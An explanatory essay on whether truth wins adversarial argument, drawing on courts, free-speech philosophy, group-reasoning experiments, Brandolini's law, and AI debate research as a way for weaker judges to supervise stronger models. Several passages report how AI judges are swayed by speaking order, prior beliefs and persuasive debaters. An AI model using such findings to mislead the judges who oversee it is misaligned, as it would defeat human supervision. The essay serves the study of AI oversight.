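# Whether truth has an advantage in open adversarial argument

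## What it would mean for truth to have an advantage

Adversarial argument is an exchange in which each side argues for a fixed or chosen answer and tries to defeat the other before an audience. Examples include court trials, televised debates between candidates, and public disputes between scientists over a vaccine. When the sides contradict each other, at most one of them is right. Defenders of the practice often claim that the true answer tends to win, and that it does so because it is true.

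The claim matters in practice in three settings. In public argument, a classic defence of free speech relies on the idea of a marketplace of ideas, in which free competition between opinions tends to make true ones prevail. In law, some systems leave fact-finding to rival lawyers and others assign it to an official, and supporters of each think their method is better at finding out what happened. The newest setting is the supervision of artificial intelligence. In AI debate, proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner, in the hope that this will let people supervise systems with more knowledge than they have.

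In these settings, an advocate is a party who presents evidence and argument for only one side. A judge is whoever decides between the sides, whether a court, a jury, a reader, the public or an AI model. The truth advantage is how much being right raises a side's chance of winning, other things equal. Most of the difficulty lies in holding other things equal.

### Two ways to run a trial

Under adversarial procedure, which is used in common-law countries such as the United States, the United Kingdom and India, each side finds and presents its own evidence, calls its own witnesses and cross-examines the other side's. The judge rules on which evidence is admissible and otherwise acts as referee, and a neutral judge or jury decides the case. Duke University's *Pathways to Justice* (2025) cites the English judge Lord Denning, who in 1957 described advocates putting weights into the scales while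 the judge waits to see which way the balance tilts. The partisanship is deliberate. American attorneys may not lie, according to LSU (Louisiana State University), but they have no duty to volunteer facts that hurt their client. A teaching module from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, *Adversarial versus inquisitorial legal systems* (2018), states the underlying assumption that competition is the best way to get at the truth.

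Under inquisitorial procedure, the tradition in civil-law countries such as France and Italy, the judge or another official directs the search for evidence. The judge decides which issues matter, gathers the evidence and questions the witnesses, and the lawyers mostly react. In the encyclopedia entry *Adversary System*, the comparative lawyer Mirjan Damaška describes this process as an official inquiry in which a nonpartisan agency prepares one case file, whereas an adversarial trial is a regulated contest between two rival cases. A German criminal court must, on its own initiative, take all the evidence that bears on its decision. If a criminal court had to stay within the parties' submissions, Damaška points out, it would, for example, convict an insane defendant who for some strategic reason failed to raise the insanity defence.

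Adversarial and inquisitorial procedure differ less than the rhetoric about them suggests. Sklansky (2009), in the *Harvard Law Review*, recalls Justice Scalia's 1991 remark that a system is adversarial if its judge decides on what the parties present and does not conduct the investigation himself. Few countries use only one procedure. French criminal courts use inquisitorial methods early on and adversarial cross-examination later, and American federal judges sentence offenders with the help of a report compiled by an official. American administrative agencies use an inquisitorial approach throughout. Comparing the two procedures therefore means comparing ways to gather and present evidence, and national averages are a poor guide to that.

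### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who thinks that truth has an advantage may mean any of the following:

1. The true side wins more than half the time.
2. The judge is more accurate after the argument than before it.
3. A contest between two advocates serves the judge better than the alternatives, namely a single advocate or a neutral inquiry.
4. Truth prevails eventually.

The first three are short-run claims about what happens in a given exchange. The last is a long-run claim about what happens after many exchanges over years or generations. None implies any of the others, as some invented figures will show.

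Suppose a judge faces 100 questions, each with one true and one false answer. Working alone, she gets 80 right. After hearing two advocates debate each question, she gets 70 right, because the debates correct 5 of her 20 mistakes but lead her to abandon 15 of her 80 correct answers. The true side wins 70 of the 100 debates, so a count of verdicts alone would suggest that truth is doing well, even though the debates made the judge less accurate. Conversely, if debates raise a judge's score from 30 to 45, they have helped her considerably, although the false side still wins most of them.

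Whether debate beats the alternative for the first judge depends on which alternative she actually had. Suppose she would get 60 answers right after hearing a lone advocate, who argues for the wrong answer half the time, and 85 after reading a neutral investigator's report. Debate then does better than the lone advocate but worse than the report.

Suppose that people reopen the same questions every ten years, and that each reopening reverses 3 in 10 of the wrong verdicts and 1 in 20 of the right ones. The 70 right verdicts become about 75 after one round and eventually settle near 86. If each reopening instead reverses 1 in 10 verdicts of either kind, the number right drifts down to 50. In general, when each round corrects a share *a* of the wrong verdicts and spoils a share *b* of the right ones, the proportion right tends towards *a*/(*a* + *b*). In this simple model, the long-run result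 doesn't depend on how truth fared in the first exchange, only on how much easier it is to reverse errors than truths.

More argument does not always help, even within one exchange. In the formal model in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025), debaters who never accept an invalid argument move steadily towards the truth as the debate lengthens. If they sometimes accept invalid arguments, further argument can move them away from the truth, and less argumentative strategies do better in long debates.

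Real judges can also be more accurate after a debate than other judges while having improved less. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had an AI model argue both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and recorded each judge's answer before and after the debate. People went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, an AI judge, went from 85.3% to 79.0%, a fall that just missed statistical significance. Truth therefore did much better with Claude Sonnet 4 than with people when measured by final verdicts, but not when measured by improvement. Not all AI judges became less accurate, as GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%.

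Comparing debate with alternatives is also difficult because researchers have to choose the alternative. AI researchers usually choose consultancy, in which one system argues for one answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. Debate tends to do better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after a session with a single advisor. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the accuracy of people who heard a single advocate was essentially unchanged, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

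But in such experiments the lone advocate, or consultant, has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges do worse under this kind of consultancy than under debate, according to the summary of earlier work in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that making the consultant defend answers it would not endorse weakens the baseline artificially. They let the lone system defend its own solution to coding and logic problems, and compared that with a debate in which a critic could agree or disagree with the solution. Debate still helped in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, and made no difference in the other two. So the handicap cannot explain all of debate's advantage, though it probably exaggerates that advantage in the experiments that impose it.

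Neither version of consultancy resembles a neutral inquiry. A lone advocate is like a barrister without an opponent, whereas an inquisitorial judge has the power to look for evidence and no side to defend. A result that debate beats consultancy therefore doesn't help settle the dispute between adversarial and inquisitorial courts.

### When a win may be credited to truth

Suppose that the true side does win, and wins often. Its being true is only one possible explanation.

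When the true side wins 80 of 100 debates, the judge may already have known the answers and voted as she would have without hearing the arguments. This is why Carro and colleagues asked judges for their answers beforehand, and arranged for about half to start from a true general belief about the topic and half from a false one. Separating the judges this way also reveals changes that an average hides. When the researchers instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold one belief or the other, overall accuracy barely changed after debate (52.3% to 50.8%). But accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among copies with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with the false belief. If anything, the debates reinforced what each group already believed.

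Courts have no such controls. Nobody polls jurors before the opening speeches, and outside the laboratory nobody knows for certain which verdict is correct. The cases that reach a jury are also unrepresentative, since most American criminal cases end in a plea bargain. Criminal procedure deliberately favours the defendant. Damaška points out that high barriers to conviction protect the innocent but let more of the guilty escape, so they may well lower the overall accuracy of verdicts. Many lawyers gladly accept that trade-off, but it means that a tally of convictions and acquittals cannot measure the truth advantage.

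The side that does better may have had the better advocate. Thomas (2023) observes in *Which is better*, a barrister's comparison of the two procedures, that the success of a cross-examination depends heavily on the cross-examiner's skill, and that a nervous first-time witness fares worse than an expert who has been cross-examined hundreds of times, whichever of them is telling the truth. Cuts to legal aid in England and Wales in 2012 left many people without a lawyer. In criminal cases the prosecution usually has far greater resources and investigative powers than the defence.

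Experimenters can deal with this by having the same advocate argue both sides. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) gives each AI debater two Elo ratings, one for defending the correct answer and one for defending the incorrect answer. Elo is a scale from chess on which the gap between two players predicts how often one beats the other. The debater's rating for correct answers minus its rating for incorrect answers directly estimates how much being right helps it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) contains the same calculation for a range of models, and the difference was positive for every one.

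That is about as close as anyone has come to measuring the truth advantage, but the measurement still includes other effects. The judge's prior knowledge raises the rating for correct answers whether or not the arguments help. The advocate's sincerity may also contribute. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that, on questions with no agreed right answer, AI models were more persuasive when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs. A capable model presumably believes more true things than false ones, so some of truth's apparent advantage may come from the model arguing better for what it believes. An advocate trained to lie well might not show this difference.

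Finally, the sides may not have had equal access to the judge. That 2025 study also found that when AI debaters speak in turn, judges favour the second. Carro and colleagues therefore had both debaters write at the same time, limited them to 100 words a turn and showed each debate in both orders. A theoretical paper, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), models debaters who give numerical answers and reveal facts to a judge one at a time. If the last word is worth up to some amount δ to the debater who has it, the debate's possible error is at least δ/2. With answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and a last word worth 0.2, the outcome can miss the truth by 0.1 or more, even when both sides argue as well as possible. So if reversing the order changes the result much, the debate is probably not tracking truth. Public argument has no rule of order, and people who hear a claim may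 never hear the reply.

### Three views

People who think truth wins argue that a false case has weak points that a true one lacks, and that a motivated opponent will find them. People who think falsehood wins reply that a liar can invent whatever persuades, and that rebutting a claim takes more work than making it. According to Brandolini's law, an internet adage, refuting nonsense takes about ten times as much effort as producing it. A third group thinks that neither has a standing advantage, and that the outcome depends on the rules of the contest, including who may speak, what they must disclose and who judges.

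These views differ on questions that evidence can help answer. One is whether the facts emerge when each advocate may withhold whatever hurts their case. Others are whether a lie can be refuted in terms a judge can follow, whether judges notice when it has been, and, in public argument, whether the refutation reaches the people who believed the lie. The views can also differ about what happens over time. A person could agree with the pessimists on all these points about a single exchange and still expect errors to be easier to dislodge than truths over a century.

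## The case that truth wins a free and open contest

People who think that truth wins seldom set out their whole argument. Aristotle, Milton, Jefferson, Mill, Holmes and, more recently, the blogger Scott Alexander each supply part of it and take the rest for granted. Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. A false claim conflicts with some of the facts, so whoever defends it has to explain those facts away.
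2. An opponent has a reason to look for the conflict.
3. The audience can recognise the conflict when the opponent points it out.
4. The audience hears both sides.

If all four hold, false cases should usually lose to true ones. Nobody has to know the answer in advance, and the advocates don't have to be honest, because each gains by exposing the other's false claims.

### A false case has more to explain

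Suppose a man says he was at home on the night of a burglary. If he was, his phone records and his neighbours' memories should match his account without any effort on his part. If he was not, he has to explain each record that places him elsewhere, and each explanation is a new claim that someone can check.

Aristotle gave an early version of this premise in his *Rhetoric*, a treatise on persuasion from the fourth century BC. He thought that a good speaker must be able to argue either side of a question, but that the facts do not support both sides equally well. Things that are true and better, he wrote, are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in". He concluded that when judges decide wrongly, the speakers on the right side are to blame for arguing badly. This claim of a truth advantage is hard to test unless the same advocate argues both sides, because anyone who accepts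 it can otherwise blame every defeat for truth on a poor speech.

Alexander made a similar point in 2017 on his blog Slate Star Codex, in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. He calls a weapon symmetric if it works equally well for either side, and gives violence and documentaries as examples. Health officials can film a moving story about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. He considers logical argument asymmetric because, when people do it properly, it can only prove things that are true.

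Alexander also counts rhetoric as symmetric, which seems to contradict Aristotle, but the two use "rhetoric" differently. Aristotle regarded appeals to pity and anger as a distraction. He thought the substance of rhetoric was the enthymeme, an informal deduction that, for a popular audience, should start from things everyone already accepts. Both writers expect truth to have an advantage in reasoning but not in stirring up feelings.

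This premise has exceptions. A claim about a conversation with no witnesses may conflict with nothing that anyone can check. People who are right may also be unable to explain why. In a later post responding to *The Secret of Our Success*, a book on cultural evolution, Alexander asked whether the asymmetry sometimes favors the wrong side. If a custom works for reasons that nobody can put into words, its critics may win the debate even though its defenders are right.

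### An opponent and a hearing

The English writers on press freedom concentrated on the fourth premise because governments were violating it. Solomon's *History Speaks* recounts that Parliament passed a law in 1643 requiring a licence for printing, and that John Milton wrote *Areopagitica* the next year to ask for the law's repeal. Milton asked, "who ever knew Truth put to the worse in a free and open encounter?" He treated the answer as obvious and assumed that readers would recognise the truth when they saw it beside its rival.

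Thomas Jefferson's *Virginia Statute for Religious Freedom*, enacted in 1786, also holds that truth will prevail if left alone, provided people can argue and debate freely. Jefferson objected to screening opinions first because an official would approve or condemn them according to how well they matched his own.

The contest Milton had in mind was less open than his question suggests. According to LitCharts, he wanted Catholicism eradicated. By 1649 his government post involved censoring books before publication, as FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, points out. This inconsistency doesn't refute his argument, but it does mean he was confident that truth would win only in a contest that excluded some views.

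Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes made a more cautious claim in his dissent in *Abrams v. United States* (1919). The US Supreme Court had upheld twenty-year prison sentences under the Sedition Act of 1918, a wartime law against dissenting speech. Holmes observed that time has overturned many beliefs people were once ready to fight for. He concluded that the best test of an idea's truth is its power to win acceptance "in the competition of the market". He claimed only that this test is better than the alternatives, which it could be and still be a poor one, and he called relying on it an experiment based on "imperfect knowledge". Economists have since questioned whether the comparison with a market supports even this limited claim.

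John Stuart Mill gave the fullest account of why the opponent matters in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that on most subjects the case for an opinion consists largely of answering the arguments for its rivals, so a person who knows only her own side has little reason to prefer it. Mill thought a teacher's summary of the opposing arguments was not enough, and that she had to hear them from people who believed them and would do their utmost to defend them. If no such people existed, someone should invent their arguments, as the Catholic Church did when it appointed a devil's advocate before making someone a saint. Mill thought people could be confident even in Newton's physics because anyone was free to attack it and it had survived.

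Mill therefore wanted every side to have an advocate good enough to make people listen, not just permission to speak. He also thought that rival doctrines more often "share the truth between them" than divide into one true and one false. When they share it, a judge who must pick one will be partly wrong. Mill valued the bystander who hears both sides and combines them. Courts and AI debates usually require a choice between fixed answers, so his argument supports them only when one of the answers is entirely right.

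### Whether the audience can tell

None of this helps if the audience can't see which side has been caught out, and Aristotle was much less confident that it can. He thought that people have enough natural instinct for the truth and usually arrive at it, but that some audiences are impossible to instruct. He also thought that jurors, who are deciding other people's affairs, tend to surrender to the speakers instead of judging between them. He approved of the Areopagus, an Athenian court that forbade speakers to stray from the point, because he thought that moving a judge to anger or pity was like warping a carpenter's rule before using it.

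Mill had an even lower estimate of people's abilities, reckoning that ninety-nine in a hundred are incapable of judging any matter that is not self-evident. He conceded that free discussion often makes committed partisans more extreme, and he placed his hopes in calmer bystanders and the gradual correction of errors. He also called the claim that truth always survives persecution a "pleasant falsehood."

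Alexander restricts the premise differently. He expects argument to work only when two people with opposing views talk to each other with no audience keeping score, and when both want to be there, respect each other, might change their minds and stick to the subject. These conditions exclude the adversarial argument of courts and televised debates. His essay defends honest discussion well, but it gives little reason to expect truth to win a contest between committed advocates.

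However, he does not think that truth needs a large advantage. He describes truth as a weak signal that many people can detect together by averaging their separate readings. For example, if each of 1,001 people judges a question correctly 52% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But if they all rely on the same misleading newspaper, their errors are not independent, and the crowd is no more reliable than one reader.

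### Group experiments on problems with a checkable answer

Psychologists have tested the third premise more directly by letting people argue about problems with a demonstrably correct answer. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) called these intellective tasks and used mathematical problems. Discussion improved performance, and the pattern that best fits such tasks is known as "truth wins", in which the group adopts the correct answer if even one member understands the problem. Laughlin and Ellis noted that this member needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the solution to the others.

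The most striking results come from the Wason selection task. In a typical version, four cards on a table show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to say which cards you must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose the E, often with the 4. The correct answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could.

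Moshman and Geil (1998) gave this task to some students individually and to others in groups of five or six. About 9% of the individuals solved it, compared with 75% of the groups. If 9% of students can solve the task alone, only about 40% of groups that size should contain someone who can. The groups did much better than that, so some must have worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone. *Reasoning as a social competence* also notes that groups sometimes outperform even their best member. Later experiments found smaller but still large gains. Success rates were 9% for individuals and 50% for groups in Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), and 20% and 63% in a later experiment by Hugo Mercier's team.

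To rule out the possibility that groups follow whoever sounds most confident, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) used written arguments in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. They asked 42 students in Paris three trick questions, including this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The correct answer is 5 cents, though 10 cents is tempting. Each student then read an earlier participant's argument, which the researchers had picked at random from two correct and two incorrect ones. The four arguments were similar in length, and none expressed confidence or doubt.

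When students with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one, 45% switched, while no student with the right answer switched to a wrong one. This is close to a measurement of truth's advantage, because ordinary participants argued both sides in writing, where delivery could not help them. However, students who had reached the right answer, 5 cents, had probably already considered 10 cents and rejected it, so they learned nothing new from the argument for it.

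Trouche and colleagues had adults and ten-year-olds solve problems alone and then in groups. The member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when she was not the most confident. Many participants could then solve new problems with the same structure, which suggests that they had understood the argument rather than just given in. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* that the right answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only see each other's answers.

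Confidence does matter in some experiments, though. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) had pairs solve easy mathematical problems. When the more confident partner was right, all 24 pairs adopted her answer. When she was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs still adopted it. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that the only person with the right answer sometimes kept quiet because they were unsure of it. An argument can't persuade anyone if nobody makes it, so premise 4 can fail even in a small group where everyone is free to speak.

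Mercier attributes the groups' success to disagreement, which forces people to evaluate more of each other's arguments. He argues that people are biased and lazy when they produce arguments but more discerning when they evaluate someone else's. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues report in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning* that most people, including specialists, underestimate how much discussion helps.

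### Why the result may not carry over

These experiments show that ordinary people can often recognise a good argument when the whole proof is in front of them. But their subject was mathematics, which Mill thought was the one field that could do without opponents, because there "all the argument is on one side". In a murder trial or a dispute about economic policy, the audience can't verify the answer by thinking harder. It has to decide which witnesses and figures to trust. Trouche and colleagues note that on general-knowledge questions, a tally of members' individual answers, weighted by confidence, can reproduce the outcome of a group's discussion, so it is less clear that arguments contribute anything there. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, however, people became more accurate after debates about obscure technical claims.

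A second difference is the participants' motives. Groups reason best when their members share an incentive to be right but disagree about the answer, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*. Advocates have no such common goal. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, Maciejovsky and Budescu tested whether this matters by replacing discussion of the Wason task with competitive auctions in which participants' interests could conflict. People learned as much as in cooperative groups, but the researchers credited this partly to payoff feedback, which jurors and voters rarely get.

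The third difference is probably the most important. In the discussion groups, the people who defended wrong answers sincerely believed them and had no reason to continue once they saw the mistake. A paid advocate for the 10-cent answer would keep going, and might change the subject, dispute the wording of the question or bury the arithmetic in irrelevant detail. Whether the honest side can always overcome such tactics is the main question in the theory of AI debate, and no experiment with cooperative groups can settle it.

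### Free speech without a guarantee

Some arguments for free speech would hold even if truth often lost. Mill argued that people who never hear their opinions challenged forget the reasons for them, and eventually what they mean. Greg Lukianoff, who heads FIRE, has argued that it is valuable to know what other people really think, particularly when they are wrong. If a large minority believes that a vaccine is poisonous, doctors and governments are better off knowing it. Mill also observed that suppressing an opinion may stop it spreading without making it disappear.

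This defence requires very little of the audience, because a false belief is informative about the people who hold it whether or not anyone refutes it. But it leaves open how many listeners the false belief will persuade in the meantime, and someone who expects it to persuade many may reasonably think the knowledge is not worth it. It also does not help a court or the supervisor of an AI system, since both need the right answer from the contest itself.

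## The case that falsehood has the edge

The claim that falsehood has the edge is stronger than the claim that truth has none. If only skill, money and luck decide who wins, the truth advantage is zero, and equally good advocates do as well with a false answer as with a true one. Falsehood has the edge only if the truth advantage is negative, meaning that an advocate does better with the false answer than she would with the true one. The oldest argument for this view supports only the claim that truth has no edge.

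### The orator and the doctor

Plato named his dialogue *Gorgias*, from the early fourth century BC, after a famous teacher of rhetoric. In it, Gorgias boasts that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for the post of city physician, the orator would win. Socrates then leads him through the following steps:

1. The orator is more convincing than the doctor only in front of a crowd, which means in front of people who don't know medicine.
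2. The doctor knows medicine and the orator does not.
3. So, among people who don't know, someone who doesn't know is more convincing than someone who does.
4. The orator therefore needs no knowledge of his subject, only a way of seeming to know more than the experts.

Gorgias is pleased with this result and asks whether it isn't very convenient to be a match for every profession after learning a single art.

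The argument is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the audience to spot the truth, because it applies where the audience most needs help. An audience that knew medicine would need neither speaker. But the orator's skill can serve any conclusion. Gorgias says he has persuaded patients to take their medicine when his brother, a doctor, could not. If the doctor and a quack each hired an equally good orator, the argument gives no reason to expect the quack to win.

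Socrates comes closer to saying that truth is at a disadvantage a little later, when he imagines a doctor and a pastry cook competing before children over which of them understands good and bad food. He says the doctor would starve. The cook can recommend whatever the children like, while the doctor can recommend only what is good for them.

### From Swift to Brandolini

Later writers looked for reasons why the true side in particular should be at a disadvantage. Jonathan Swift, writing in the Tory paper The Examiner in November 1710, blamed speed: "Falsehood flies, and truth comes limping after it". A lie that people believe for only an hour may already have had its effect, and he compared the late correction to a physician who finds the right medicine after the patient is dead. (The version in which a lie travels halfway around the world while truth puts on its boots is often credited to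 Mark Twain, but O'Toole (2023), in *variation on a theme*, calls that attribution apocryphal.) Swift's point is strongest when the audience must decide by a certain date, as in an election, and can't easily change its mind afterwards. He still ended his essay by agreeing that truth will at last prevail, however late.

In *Economic Sophisms* (1845), the French economist Frédéric Bastiat defended free trade against people who wanted tariffs to protect French industry. He complained that his opponents needed only a few words to state a half-truth, while he needed "long and arid dissertations" to show that it was one. For example, anyone can see the thirty workmen who lose their jobs to a new machine, but to judge whether the machine does harm overall, you have to follow its effects on prices, on what buyers do with the money they save, and on employment elsewhere. Bastiat added that people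 call anyone who does this a theorist.

He thought most protectionists were sincere, so his argument doesn't depend on anyone lying. The advantage he describes goes to whichever side can point to a concentrated and visible effect, whether or not that side is right. On tariffs, he thought that side was wrong. But if a factory is poisoning a town's river and its owners defend it by citing diffuse benefits to the national economy, the case against the factory is the brief and vivid one, and it may well be true.

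The modern version comes from Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, who posted on Twitter in January 2013 that the energy it takes to refute bullshit is "an order of magnitude bigger" than the energy it takes to produce it. According to The Daily Omnivore's *Brandolini's Law* (2021), he wrote this after watching the journalist Marco Travaglio and the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi attack each other on a talk show, having just read Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The adage spread widely in 2014, after someone tweeted a photograph of one of his conference slides. The Russian physicist Sergey Lopatnikov had made a similar point in an anonymous 2005 essay about texts in which each phrase takes a paragraph to answer, and the Italian blogger Uriel Fanelli had put forward a cruder "mountain of shit theory" in 2010.

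### Why refuting might be harder

Brandolini's law says that refuting costs more but doesn't say why. People who accept it give several reasons, which can hold or fail separately.

One argument is that a liar has more stories to choose from, because there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. He can pick the false story that is hardest to check. This is a reply to the argument that a false alibi has to explain away phone records and neighbours' memories. A careful liar will say that he left his phone at home and went for a walk alone, which his phone records can't contradict. But he can only do this where the evidence leaves room, and fingerprints and a video leave very little.

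A speaker can also make more claims than anyone has time to answer. The American anthropologist Eugenie Scott named this tactic the Gish gallop in the 1990s, after Duane Gish, a creationist known for using it in debates about evolution. Suppose each side has ten minutes, and a claim takes ten seconds to make and a hundred to refute. The galloper can make 60 claims, and the opponent can answer only six. The opponent will naturally choose the weakest six, so a listener who sees them all refuted still can't tell whether the other 54 are sound.

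The listener would learn much more if the judge picked the six claims at random. If half of the 60 were true, all six would be false only about once in 84 times. How well the gallop works therefore depends heavily on the format. A gallop is also hard to tell from an honest case with many parts, and calling a case a Gish gallop can be an easy way to avoid answering a speaker who has sixty good reasons.

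The refuter may also have to meet a higher standard of proof. The statistician Andrew Gelman suggested this in a discussion of the adage, pointing out that it is much easier to suggest that something might be true than to show conclusively that it is not. His example was cold fusion, where a single anomalous experiment got a great deal of attention and finding out what had gone wrong took a lot of work.

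Suppose, for example, that a trial with 100 people finds that a diet supplement raises test scores by 4 points, with a standard error of 2, which is just enough to count as statistically significant. A second trial of the same size finds no effect, but its margin of error is still about 4 points either way, so it barely conflicts with the first. To rule out an effect of more than 1 point, a critic needs a margin a quarter as wide. Since the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, that takes 1,600 people, sixteen times as many as in the original trial.

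Another reason is that some speakers don't care whether they are right. In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished these bullshitters, who pay no attention to the truth, from liars, who have to keep track of it to steer people away from it. Three centuries earlier, Swift had described a politician who considered only whether a statement was convenient to affirm or deny at that moment, and who needed only a short memory. Proving such a speaker wrong achieves little, because he was never committed to the claim and has another ready. Gelman added that such people are more likely to attack their critics personally, and that some critics decide that challenging them isn't worth the trouble.

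This helps falsehood only if listeners don't hold contradictions against the speaker. A cross-examiner can easily discredit a witness who reverses himself every half hour. The advantage also depends on the true side arguing scrupulously. An advocate who attacks nonsense with any argument available spends no more effort than the person who produced it, so the advantage disappears when both are equally careless.

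### Giving people reasons for what they already believe

The arguments so far assume that the audience wants to know the answer. Williams (2022), in *The marketplace of rationalizations*, drops that assumption. People value some beliefs because they are comforting, or because sharing them shows loyalty to a group. But nobody can simply decide to believe something, so people who want to hold a belief need reasons that seem to support its truth. Williams calls these reasons rationalizations.

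When many people want to hold the same belief, newspapers, pundits and bloggers compete to supply the best justifications for it in return for money, attention and status. Williams expects this competition to reward the talents of lawyers and press secretaries rather than those of good forecasters, who tend to be self-critical and open about uncertainty. The marketplace of ideas might therefore work very well as a market without favouring the truth, because its customers want justifications rather than accuracy.

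He cites evidence from American politics. Partisans will pay to avoid hearing the other side's arguments, which makes little sense if all they want is accurate news. Newspapers' political slant follows the politics of their readers, and two papers with the same owner are no more alike than two picked at random. The federal deficit more than halved during Bill Clinton's first term, yet Republicans who were moderately well informed about politics were more mistaken about it than those who knew least.

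Williams describes his paper as speculative, and the evidence fits other explanations to some extent. Readers may choose a newspaper they agree with because they think it is more reliable. The market also supplies justifications for true beliefs when people want them, so it harms truth only on questions where the popular belief is wrong. Even then, a justification is useless to someone who can see that it is false. Williams cites an experiment in which people gave up a favoured opinion once the evidence against it became overwhelming.

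If Williams is right, though, Brandolini's law misses much of the problem, because he thinks rationalizations are rarely outright falsehoods. Newspapers with mostly Democratic readers give more space to Republican scandals, and those with mostly Republican readers give more space to Democratic ones, yet every story may be accurate. An opponent who wants to correct the impression then has no false sentence to refute. She has to show what the paper left out, which is the long and dull work that Bastiat complained of. Unlike jurors, readers can also stop listening to her at any time.

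### Is it ten times harder?

Brandolini's law holds that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. The "order of magnitude" is a figure of speech, since Brandolini didn't measure anything and "energy" here has no unit. Itamar's *Brandolini's Law* calls the claim a general observation, not an empirical fact, and proposes a weaker version, that bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create. Researchers have measured some effects of refutation, but not this ratio.

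Gelman asked when the principle is true and when it is not. One of his readers said it is plainly false in mathematics, where experts often find the mistake in a supposed solution to a famous problem very quickly. The same reader mentioned Brian Wansink, a food psychologist who spent decades building up research that was later discredited, and many of whose errors were elementary. Another reader thought Wansink's case supported the principle, because the time needed to refute him should include the time it takes to remove his conclusions from popular beliefs about eating.

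They disagreed about what counts as refuting a claim. An expert can find an error in minutes, but explaining it to a layperson takes longer, and reaching everyone who heard the original claim may take years. It also matters whether the critic must prove the claim false or only show that nobody has good evidence for it. Gelman's example is the claim that beautiful parents are more likely than others to have daughters. Proving it false would be hard, perhaps impossible, but showing that the published evidence is extremely weak is fairly easy. In the supplement example, the critic needs 1,600 people to prove the claim false, but perhaps only an afternoon with the original data to show that the evidence for it is poor.

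Memorable examples make nonsense seem harder to refute than it is on average. Most nonsense convinces nobody, and nobody bothers to refute it, so the claims people remember are the ones that stuck. Gelman accepted this selection effect as a good point when a reader raised it. But a skilled opponent will also pick claims that stick, so the effect is little comfort to someone arguing against one.

Even if refuting a falsehood takes ten times the effort of producing it, that wouldn't determine which side wins. The effort of producing a falsehood should arguably include the effort of everyone who repeats it. A refutation can also be reused, which is why Bastiat published his as a handbook for readers who had no time to work out the answers themselves. He had to answer a half-truth only once, however many protectionists repeated it. The tenfold ratio puts the refuter at the greatest disadvantage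 when the other side keeps inventing new claims.

### One error is enough

Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper think the asymmetry favours the critic. Popper pointed out that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, while a single black one refutes it. Elliot Temple, who builds on Popper, argues in *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms* that errors matter more than merits, just as one engine fault can crash an otherwise good aeroplane. *Brandolini's Law*, a glossary entry on his ideas, applies this to the adage. It argues that one decisive error defeats a claim, however little effort went into making it, and that people who think refutation takes more work wrongly assume a critic has to cancel every point in a claim's favour. On Temple's view, a claim with no support doesn't need a rebuttal at all, so the critic can just ask "Source?", which takes less effort than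 lying.

The logic is sound for claims like the one about swans, but a fabricator can choose a claim that has no counterexample, such as "there is a secret memo." Popper himself held that no observation can refute a bare claim that something exists somewhere. A commenter on *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms* raised a different difficulty: people can criticise criticisms too, so knowing that an objection is decisive may be as hard as knowing that a proof is. Temple answers that a decisive criticism need only be incompatible with the claim, not beyond challenge. That definition is reasonable, but a judge who hears the criticism and a reply to it still has to decide which is right.

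Temple's argument therefore assumes that the audience will give an unsupported claim no credit, recognize that the error is fatal rather than a detail, and not be impressed by the fifty claims that nobody answered. Suppose a talk-show guest says that a minister took a bribe, and the minister asks for the source. Viewers who follow Temple's rule will dismiss the accusation until the guest names one, but those who think an accusation must have some basis will still suspect the minister. The rule can also work against the truth, if the guest is right but can't reveal who told her.

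The glossary entry concedes that clear counterexamples aren't always available, and that a liar who invents sources can force his critic to do real research. It also points out that Brandolini's law conflicts with Hitchens's razor, the maxim that claims made without evidence can be dismissed without evidence. But the razor only entitles a critic to dismiss a claim, while Brandolini's law is about the effort it takes to persuade other people. A criminal court brings the two closer together by putting the burden of proof on the prosecution, so that a defendant can win without proving anything, but nobody has to enforce such a rule on a talk show.

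## The case that the rules of the contest decide

A talk-show audience might condemn a minister accused of bribery when a criminal court would acquit on the same evidence. People who think the rules decide the outcome consider this typical, and they add that what the speakers stand to gain and what the audience wants also matter.

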